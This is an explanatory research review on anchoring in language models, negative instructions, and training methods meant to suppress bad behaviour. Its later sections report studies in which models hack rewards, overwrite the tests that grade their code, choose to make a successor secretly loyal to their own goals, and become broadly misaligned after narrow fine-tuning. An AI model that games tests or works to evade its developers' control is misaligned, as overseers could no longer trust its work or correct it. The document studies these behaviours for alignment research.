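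*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) stayed closer to the 1974 experiment, with anchors of 10 and 65 and questions about United Nations membership. The six models were small and already old, the largest being Llama-2-7B. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of each answer from 0% to 100% and used these to average the answers. The typical gap between high and low anchors was 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13. The gap in people was 20 points, but that figure comes from a single question, so it doesn't show that models are less susceptible.

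*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) has the best control for a neutral mention. Four Qwen and Llama models answered 100 questions with nine numerical options each. The prompt included a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low number, a high number or a string of X's of the same length. Both numbers were always among the nine options, so only the sentence could cause a difference. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options, and the high number raised it by 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

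Mentioning a number can therefore shift a model's answers toward it, even when the sentence has nothing to do with the question. But when Owusu and colleagues offered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only two options, mentioning the high number lowered the average answer by 42% of the range. They regard such short lists as unstable, which is partly why they used nine options.

### How the number reaches the answer

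Owusu and colleagues also looked for the connections inside each model that carry the effect. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the gap between the model's preferences for the correct option and for the anchor. They then kept the highest-ranked connections as they were in the run without a number and replaced everything else with activity from the run with a number. If a few connections are enough to restore the original gap, they probably carry most of the effect.

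Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of the top 5% of connections, and connections chosen for one anchor worked almost as well for the other. We would expect this if the model copies a number it has seen, since copying works the same way for high and low numbers. But the score compares only the anchor with the correct option, so it can't distinguish copying from an estimate that drifts toward the anchor.

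Owusu and colleagues found the important connections in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. Huang and colleagues, using ten questions, also found the effect in the earlier layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The studies of banned words showed a similar split between Qwen and Llama, but they used different tools. Owusu and colleagues used the same tools on both families, so their result makes it more likely that the models themselves differ.

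Further training can also change which connections matter. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the original Qwen2.5-7B restored 92% of the gap in that model, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. A remedy that alters particular connections might therefore stop working after the model is updated.

Valencia-Clavijo used a simpler method that doesn't look inside the model. It removes every combination of parts from the prompt and measures how much the anchor contributes to the probability of each answer. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor often raised the estimate but contributed less than the low anchor. These results can both be true because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers, so it measures whether the anchor makes percentages more likely in general, not whether it favors high ones.

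### Whether longer reasoning weakens the pull

Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning reduces anchoring more than the other remedies they tried. Their two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, but GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher. The models also differed in size and training, and DeepSeek-R1 had drafted many of the questions. When two non-reasoning models were told to set out a standard for judging the question before answering, anchoring fell from 35% to 25% of questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but stayed at about 40% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anchoring rose slightly in both models when they were only asked to think carefully.

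*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a fairer comparison by pairing each reasoning model with a similar model, or the same one, without reasoning. Seven models answered questions about management decisions in 12,350 calls. The questions tested six human biases, with five scenarios for each, and the models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. Kraishan measured how far the answers shifted between versions with and without the biasing element, as a share of the scale.

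Anchoring was the only bias that had the same direction as in people. It appeared in all seven models, with an average shift of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss, was reliably reversed. A general tendency to imitate human errors would not produce this pattern. Anchoring may differ because it requires only that a number in the prompt make similar numbers more likely.

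Kraishan found no reliable reduction in bias with longer reasoning, either across the six biases or for anchoring alone, but the amount of reasoning varied less than planned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 0 and 620 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often did not stay within the limits. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that reason at much greater length, and the anchoring test used only five scenarios.

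The two studies' results may also differ because Huang and colleagues asked mostly factual questions. Reasoning can help a model work out the number of fjords in Norway, but a management decision often has no factual answer. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if wrong, and were susceptible when unsure. If that pattern holds here, reasoning should help when it makes the model surer of an answer. The pattern would also fit the experiments on words and game moves, where a mention boosted unlikely candidates most.

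### Numbers the model is told to disregard

A user who can't remove a number from a prompt might tell the model to ignore it. Lou and Sun tried this on older models in 2024. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), neither that instruction nor step-by-step reasoning fully removed the number's effect.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a similar warning on models that grade text. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with either no background information or a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. The researchers chose the earlier score at random, always below the 4.0 needed for acceptance. Seven models gave lower grades with the note, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (by 0.71 points) and GPT-4.1 (by 0.41). A warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect, though the researchers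 tested the warning only on GPT-4.1 with one text.

It isn't clear that the number itself pulled the grades down. An anchor of 1 should lower a grade more than an anchor of 3.5, but in GPT-4.1, changing the score in the note had much less effect than adding the note. The model may instead have treated the note as evidence that an earlier judge had found something wrong with the text, which would be reasonable, since nobody told it that the score was random.

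In a separate test on company data, the note contained an earlier label instead of a score. When that label was wrong, about 10% of previously correct judgments changed to match it. Here the warning did improve accuracy, so it may work better for some tasks than for others.

Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, though only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of its original size. It should have increased if repeating a number always strengthened its effect. The drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). With five scenarios, a test that only counts how many improved can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because even five out of five gives *p* = 0.0625. Kraishan also didn't have models restate something irrelevant, so any benefit might come from writing a sentence before answering rather than from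 restating the numbers.

Comparing three prompts can also show what an instruction to ignore information does. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 estimate how likely an outcome of an everyday event was. The prompt either left out what had happened, told the model that the outcome had occurred, or told it this and instructed it to set the outcome aside. Jhang mainly studied whether requesting several estimates improves answers, but the same three prompts would work for numbers. Jhang also presented identical numbers either as random or as coming from a reliable source, which helps to separate anchoring from the sensible use of a hint.

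### Forbidding a model to reveal an answer it knows

Developers often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning. They can show a model a question and its answer, ask it to write the reasoning, and train other models on the result. But the model may justify the answer without showing how to reach it. An obvious remedy is to forbid the model to reveal the answer while it reasons.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that forbidding a model to reveal an answer it has been shown makes its reasoning depend more on that answer. They explain the result with Wegner's ironic process theory. Their neutral prompt showed the answer and asked for an explanation. The prohibited version added, three times, that the explanation must not state or hint at the answer. A sterner version also threatened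 punishment.

Their main measure uses entropy, *H*, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. At five points in the finished reasoning, they calculated

gap = *H*(next token, answer hidden) − *H*(next token, answer visible).

A large gap means that seeing the answer makes the text much easier to predict. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model, and are multiplied by 100.

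| How the model wrote the reasoning | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 2.3 |
| Seeing the answer | 31.5 |
| Seeing the answer, forbidden to reveal it | 34.7 |
| Seeing the answer, forbidden with a threat | 34.7 |

Showing the answer accounts for about 90% of the increase over reasoning written without it, and the ban accounts for the rest. In Qwen3-8B, the ban made almost no difference. With the measure rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the gap rose from 49.6 to 50.8, compared with 47.5 to 52.5 in the smaller model.

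As with the traces of banned words, a model may have to keep track of the answer to obey the ban, so a larger gap also doesn't mean that the answer pulled the reasoning toward itself. The answer was slightly harder to recover from reasoning written under the ban, which was the purpose of the ban.

The increase also depends on the wording and the measure. Two other suppression prompts produced gaps of 30.4 and 29.9, slightly below the neutral prompt's gap. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, and the apparent ironic effect largely disappeared when Peng and colleagues recalculated it against a better baseline. They had good reason to replace that measure, because it was sensitive to text length. They have not tested whether the model monitors for the forbidden answer, so the evidence for an ironic process is weak.

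Their own remedy is to have the model write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then follow it. This reduced the gap to 22.8. Like Wegner's red Volkswagen, the outline provides something else to focus on, but the outline prompt differs from the others in too many ways to show that removing the ban caused the improvement.

### Options named as wrong

A multiple-choice prompt can identify one option as wrong. Unlike a random number, this is useful information, so a model might do better even if naming the option also primed the model to choose it. This may have happened when Cheng and colleagues labeled wrong drafts on general knowledge questions.

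*PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) used process of elimination to improve models' answers on eight reasoning tasks. The method scores all the options, masks those that look wrong, and has the model choose from the rest. The model can't copy the rejected options because they are masked before its final choice, so the result doesn't show how well a model avoids a wrong option that remains in the prompt.

Models of that period were also poor at identifying wrong options. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) gave models questions with two options and asked them to pick the incorrect one. This should be as easy as picking the correct one, since identifying either option identifies the other, but the models did it unreliably. With more options to eliminate, a model has more chances to make this mistake, and it can't recover the right answer once it has eliminated it. Current models may not share this weakness,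 but the experiment shows that a model can answer a question correctly and still fail when told to pick the wrong option.

A neutral mention, a rejected option and a ban call for different responses, even when all three contain the same number. Suppose a question offers 15, 27, 49 and 80 as possible answers:

| Sentence in the prompt | What it says about the answer | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
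| "The slot machine stopped on 49." | Nothing | Answer as if the sentence were absent |
| "The answer is not 49." | 49 is wrong | Choose among the other three |
| "Do not write 49." | Nothing | Avoid writing 49, even if it is correct |
| "Ignore the number 49 above." | Nothing | Answer as if the number had not come up, even if that means answering 49 |

Fewer answers of 49 count as a success after the second and third sentences, but as a failure after the first and fourth. The distinction also matters for banned words. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France because it may not write "Paris" has avoided the word, but it has treated the ban as evidence that Paris is the wrong answer.

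## Training on text that describes, labels or penalises bad behaviour

Suppose a shop wants to train a model on its old customer emails, but some of them are rude. It could remove the rude emails, which developers call filtering. It could keep them and label each one as bad, or pair each with a polite reply and train the model to prefer the polite one. Even without rude emails, the model might learn about rudeness from articles about how badly shop assistants treat people. Only filtering keeps rudeness out of the training text, but in experiments on other kinds of bad behavior, some alternatives suppressed the behavior better than filtering did.

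### Documents that describe a behavior

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict ordinary text, much of it from the web. That text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. If a model learns from these stories and articles how AI systems behave, it might behave the same way when acting as an AI assistant.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about a fictional Claude. In one set Claude often hacks its reward, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss the behavior but contain no examples of it.

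The researchers then trained several models on one set or the other. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training on those in which it doesn't. The two sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference probably comes from how Claude behaves in them rather than from the mention of hacking.

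One result looks a little like priming. Before this training, the largest model reasoned about maximizing its reward in 0.5% of responses. This rose to 7.3% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, but it also rose to 2.2% after training on the other documents. Some of those other documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, so the model may have absorbed that argument and not just the topic.

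Realistic further training mostly removed the worst effects. After training on the documents and minimal training on answer format, a Haiku model tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents. Training it as an assistant brought this to about zero. The same training removed the increase in deception, except in one variant, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking also remained, though some may be due to chance.

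The models may not have lost the tendency completely. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward seeking after further training and put them in an environment that rewarded hacking. The models previously trained on the documents in which Claude hacks ended up seeking reward substantially more often than the others.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which let them control the text about AI in the training data. They tested each model on questions with two possible actions, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and the misaligned choice is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

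The added documents describe AI systems choosing the aligned or the misaligned action in similar situations. They made up about 1% of the training text when the researchers added them throughout. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
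|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added in the last tenth | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned AI added in the last tenth | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1% | 15% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence by itself. A model that answered at random would score 50%, and the score did not rise on a second set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The results for documents added late are more convincing because they are well above chance and also appeared on the second set.

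Training on text about aligned AI reduced misaligned behavior much more than filtering did. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so training on them made the behavior less likely even though they mention it. The training also lowered the models' average score on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behavior makes it easier for later training to target. But they could do only one training run for each condition, and they can't explain why the first model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped early in the last tenth of pretraining, when its training data still contained the same share of documents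 about misaligned AI.

These questions closely resemble the situations in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. After pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on roughly 340 million tokens of text about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on math, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

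On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the third model or better. The models did not differ reliably on agentic tasks. On one conversation test, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on text about aligned AI. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to a model, or may make the model better at noticing that it is being tested.

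### Labels that separate good text from bad

A control token is a marker that developers add to training text to record some property of it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a program that detects toxic language, such as insults and threats, to score every sentence in their training data. They put a "good" marker before each sentence that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the sentences and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are their markers, training maximizes

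log π(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. The model therefore learns what good and bad sentences look like and which marker goes with which. To use the model, the researchers start its text with the "good" marker.

Labeling the training text reduced the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models were small, with 124 million parameters. The same program labeled the training text and graded the output, which may exaggerate the benefit. Filtering came second on toxicity. It was better than labels at making models follow a style guide for code, but it harmed general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. None of the methods made the models fully robust. When another model searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, it was still finding prompts that drew out worse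 text after ten rounds.

Labels worked much less well in the prompt experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where a wrong draft usually lowered accuracy even when the prompt labeled it incorrect. One likely reason is that the models could copy the draft from the prompt. A model trained with control tokens starts writing with no bad text in its prompt. It has also had many training examples from which to learn what the tokens predict.

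The label doesn't have to express a judgment. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of each document's source before its text. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. Starting the trained model's output with Wikipedia's address made the output much less toxic. The address also helped a model trained without such labels, but less. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

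### Keeping bad text so that the model can recognize it

Unlabelled bad text can also help later training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text, with or without added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They then tried several ways of making the output less toxic. In the results below, scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

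| Countermeasure | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful, non-toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |

As in the Taboo experiment, steering pushes the model's internal activity away from a concept, here toxicity. Li and colleagues argue that when a model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other concepts, so steering disturbs them too. Medium steering harmed the 4chan model's general ability to predict text, but even weak steering made that model less toxic than medium steering made the clean model, and with less harm to prediction.

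On a second set of test questions, telling the clean model to avoid toxic content barely changed its score (31.2 before, 31.0 after), while the same instruction cut the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 24.8. Negative instructions may therefore work better if the model has learned about the content they forbid.

Filtering out the 4chan posts is better if the model will get no further treatment, since adding them made the untreated model more toxic. Steering worked best when 10% of the training data came from 4chan and became less effective above that share.

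Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to keep the benefit without teaching the model to write toxic text. In ordinary training, each token has a cost of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it, and training lowers the total cost. They changed the cost for tokens in toxic sentences in one of two ways:

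- The masked version sets the cost to 0, so the model gains nothing by predicting these tokens.
- The penalized version sets it to −log(1 − *p*), which grows as the model finds the token more likely.

In both versions the model still reads the toxic sentences and has to make sense of them to predict the ordinary sentences that follow.

A test of this on another model, with about a billion parameters, used Reddit discussions that contained toxic comments. Filtering out the toxic sentences did not help the model recognize toxicity. Ordinary training on them helped, but also made the output more toxic. Models trained with either new version recognized toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced less of it.

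The penalized version also showed a mild form of overextended avoidance. It was worse at predicting *harmless* Reddit text than the masked and filtered versions, with a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) of 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking and 17.2 for filtering. The original model, which had not trained on these discussions, scored 18.8. The penalty on toxic comments therefore prevented the model from learning some of what it would otherwise have learned from the harmless ones.

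In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented authors while treating the authors' names as risky tokens. The test questions contained the names, and the original model repeated a name in 57.5% of its answers. That rate fell to 4.1% with masking and 1.5% with the penalty, and the models often wrote "she" or "he" instead. Training can evidently overcome the tendency to copy a word from the prompt, even without a penalty. With masking, the model may have learned to start sentences with pronouns because training did not reward it for starting them with names. Both methods also produced fewer fully correct answers than ordinary training, 20.8% and 22.3% compared with 28.2%.

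### Training a model to prefer one answer to another

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares how much the probability of each answer has changed since this training began:

*m* = [ln π(*y*⁺) − ln π₀(*y*⁺)] − [ln π(*y*⁻) − ln π₀(*y*⁻)]

loss = −ln σ(β*m*)

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a positive constant, and σ is the S-shaped function from Rana's curve. Training lowers the loss by making *m* larger, which widens the gap between the two answers.

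This formula doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its probability falls from 20% to 10% while the rejected answer's falls from 10% to 1%. The preferred answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now ten times as likely, so the training has succeeded by this measure. But the total probability of all other answers, which nobody has rated, has risen from 70% to 89%.

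Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and show that it can happen even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely.

Their explanation is that a model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each word it can produce. In a simplified version of the model, a training step changes the log-probability of any other word *z* in proportion to

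*w*(*z*) · [*w*(*y*⁺) − *w*(*y*⁻)],

apart from a term that is the same for every word. The product is large when the vector for *z* points in the same direction as the difference in brackets. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other can cancel much of what they share, including the negative meaning. What remains may point towards "Yes".

Training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training penalised one refusal to favour another. When the researchers trained only on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar in the model's internal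 representations, the refusal rate rose. Comparing the answers' wording did not reliably identify the harmful pairs.

Displacement often does no harm, because the probability can move to answers that are just as good. Preference training has improved many models. But *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning. Few answers to such problems are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses is likely to move to a wrong one.

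The danger also depends on how likely the rejected answer already was. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that penalising an answer moves most of its lost probability to the most likely of the other answers. The less likely the penalised answer was, the more probability the remaining answers lose as well. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens the penalty on answers that are already very unlikely. When a model would hardly ever have said something, banning it in a prompt may make it more likely, and penalising it in training may make harmless alternatives less likely.

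Researchers were still working on remedies in 2026. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the problem to a few tokens whose probability collapses, and adds a term that limits the collapse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss function itself, though its main tests use one model and one dataset. *ACPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle images, directing most of the training pressure at the rejected answer while keeping the preferred answer's probability steady.

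### Why near misses can both help and harm

Razin and colleagues advise against training on pairs of similar answers, which seems to contradict the finding that models learn most from wrong answers that are nearly right. In Hamdan and Yuret's experiments, training Mistral-7B on right answers alone raised its accuracy on school science questions from 60% to 66%, and adding plausible wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came from a few hundred examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one.

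Training on right answers alone hardly reduced the probability of plausible mistakes. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned the science and that the wrong answers taught it to separate facts from claims that only sound right. The model may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help on a multiple-choice test but not elsewhere.

The method subtracts the scores of a version of the model trained on wrong answers. It avoids displacement because it doesn't penalize anything. The combined model also chooses only among the options it is given, so probability can't shift to an answer that isn't on the list. This restriction makes the method hard to use for writing text, and the gain to 81% doesn't show what effect the same wrong answers would have in DPO.

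In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the damage came from penalising acceptable refusals that were slightly worse than the preferred ones. These weren't near misses in Winston's sense, because they were still examples of what the model should do, and penalising them teaches the model to avoid it. A shop takes the same risk if it trains a model on pairs of polite emails and rejects the clumsier one in each.

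### What decides whether training instills or suppresses a behavior

Training makes some text more likely in some contexts, so its effect on a model's behavior depends on whether those contexts come up in use. Training on articles about AI assistants that hack their rewards makes hacking more likely when the model acts as an AI assistant, which is how people will use it. If the model is instead trained on a rude email that follows a "bad" marker, rudeness becomes more likely after that marker, but the shop using the model will never include the marker in a prompt. Masking the bad text during training removes the direct incentive to produce it, while penalising it makes it less likely, along with other text that the model represents similarly.

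On this account, merely mentioning a behavior should have little effect, which fits the results for documents about AI systems that consider misbehaving and decide against it. Plain bad text should instill the behavior, as the 4chan posts did before any countermeasure. But the account doesn't explain why later training sometimes reverses the effect. Models behaved better after further training when the 4chan posts or the documents about misaligned AI had been spread through pretraining, but worse when documents were added near the end. The order of training may matter as much as the content, but this is still a guess because the study of misaligned AI had only one run per condition.

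It's also hard to rank the treatments, because the studies used different models and different kinds of bad behavior. Korbak and colleagues compared filtering, labels and a penalty on the same text, but only in tiny models. Their penalty worked well against toxicity but barely reduced leaks of personal information or violations of code style. A better test would train copies of one larger model on the same bad text, with a different treatment for each copy, and measure both the bad behavior and harmless behavior that resembles it, before and after post-training.

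Inoculation prompting, like a marker, ties bad text to a context that won't come up in use. It adds an instruction to produce the bad behavior to the training prompts and leaves that instruction out afterwards.

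## Training that asks for the bad behaviour in order to prevent it

Inoculation prompting is most useful when bad text also contains something worth learning. Suppose a shop trains a model on its past emails, and only the rude ones explain its delivery rules correctly. Filtering them out would lose those explanations. The shop could instead put "write a rude reply" before each rude email in the training data, then leave that line out when the model answers customers. If the method works, the model learns the delivery rules and is no ruder than before.

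### Insecure code from start to finish

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user and found that the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that results from training on a narrow bad behavior.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent the spread in GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model:

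1. They took the original training examples, in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole.
2. They put the same system prompt before every example: "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples.
4. They removed the system prompt, asked the model eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and had another model grade the answers.

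Models fine-tuned on the same code without the system prompt gave harmful answers to some of these questions. The inoculated models almost never did, but they still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the system prompt described a broad trait, malice, rather than the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

The protection depended on the system prompt's content and exact wording. A prompt that described code with subtle errors also worked, while a placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not. "You are evil" gave much less protection than "You are malicious."

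A training instruction can also suppress the trait it names. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish." When tested without that instruction, the model answered other questions in capitalized English 75% of the time under one neutral prompt and 35% under another, although the training data contained no capitalized English. A model trained without the instruction did so at most 2% of the time.

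### Stronger requests protect better

In the same month, a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on small models in four settings. Each set of training data taught a useful skill along with an unwanted side effect. The last column shows how closely an instruction's tendency to elicit the side effect before training matched how well it protected against the side effect afterwards, where 1 is a perfect match.

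| Skill | Side effect | What the instruction asked for or stated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | Code that passes only the test shown | Code that fails on all other inputs | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | Reviews that mention ambiance are more positive | 0.90 |
| Finding common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | Behaving as if the user's answer is correct | 0.57 |
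| Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | A very mean and disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

In every setting, well-chosen instructions reduced the side effect and preserved most of the skill. Even when every Python example cheated, two of the four instructions left Qwen2-7B writing more correct programs than before training. Instructions unrelated to the side effect, such as "Do not write any code in C#," worked much less well, as did training normally and asking for good behavior only afterwards.

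The correlations suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that makes it behave worst, which takes little compute. But this method isn't fully reliable. Three instructions made the model agree with many wrong answers before training but still protected poorly. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" also made the protection much weaker.

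### Why a request might protect

Wichers and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If an instruction already makes the model rude, training on rude emails has little left to teach it about rudeness. In their model, the effect of training is

*T*(after) − *T*(before) = *k* · [*T*\* − *T*(instructed)].

*T*(before) and *T*(after) are the rates of the behavior without the instruction, before and after training. *T*(instructed) is the untrained model's rate with the instruction, and *T*\* is the rate that the training data rewards. The bracket is the change that training makes while the instruction is present, and *k* is the share of it that remains when the instruction is removed.

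Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's model is rude in 10% of its replies before training, 90% of the training emails are rude, and *k* is 0.8.

| Instruction during training | Rude before training, with the instruction | Rude after training, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| Mild | 40% | 50% |
| Strong | 85% | 14% |
| Extreme | 100% | 2% |

The first row has no instruction that can be removed, so the whole change remains. In the last row, the instruction makes the model ruder than the emails, so training teaches it to be less rude.

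The same effect can limit the learning of useful skills, because an instruction that already elicits a skill leaves less of it to learn. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, asking for brevity during training kept the model from learning almost all of the brevity, but it still learned most of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

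Across eight traits in these experiments, *k* was close to 1. However, GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so *k* may be lower when a model trains on text unlike its own.

One of the main results doesn't fit the formula if *k* is near 1. None of the instructions made Qwen2-7B cheat on Python problems before training, so it should still have had all of the cheating to learn, yet the instructions protected it. The formula allows this only if *k* is low, meaning that the model learns to cheat but does so mainly when the instruction is present. Alternatively, the model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training, after which the instruction did elicit cheating.

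If the instruction leaves the model nothing to learn, the bad behaviour should be no easier to bring out after training than before. If the model has instead learned the behaviour and tied it to the instruction, a similar instruction could bring it back.

### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

The two October papers studied models fine-tuned on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so a model that finds a way to cheat can learn to cheat more. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation during reinforcement learning, using an environment similar to those used to train Claude. The system prompt presented this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, as acceptable. The models kept cheating, but emergent misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

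As with the insecure code, the models kept the narrow behavior, but it mostly stopped spreading. The formula doesn't explain this well, because the models did learn to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their pretraining text to associate cheating with wider misalignment, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. With permission, a model can cheat and still be a helpful assistant, rather than learning to be disobedient as it would if it cheated after being told not to.

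Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the company's risk reports as described by Africa and Holmes (2026) in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They also cite work by Wong and colleagues (2026) in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking itself.

The timing of the permission seems to matter. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers added the permission to finished attempts and then fine-tuned a model on them. That model was still misaligned, especially on agentic tasks. In the main experiment, the model had permission while it was choosing what to do, so its own attempts already fitted the instruction.

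### The behavior returns with its cue

Anthropic measured the 75% to 90% reduction without the permissive instruction in the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a prompt resembles the training instruction. The title refers to misalignment that appears only with such a cue.

The first experiment repeated the insecure code training with GPT-4.1 and the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The inoculated models became misaligned again under harmless system prompts, including "You are a truthful assistant." Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned under these prompts. This counts against the idea that the instruction had left the models nothing to learn.

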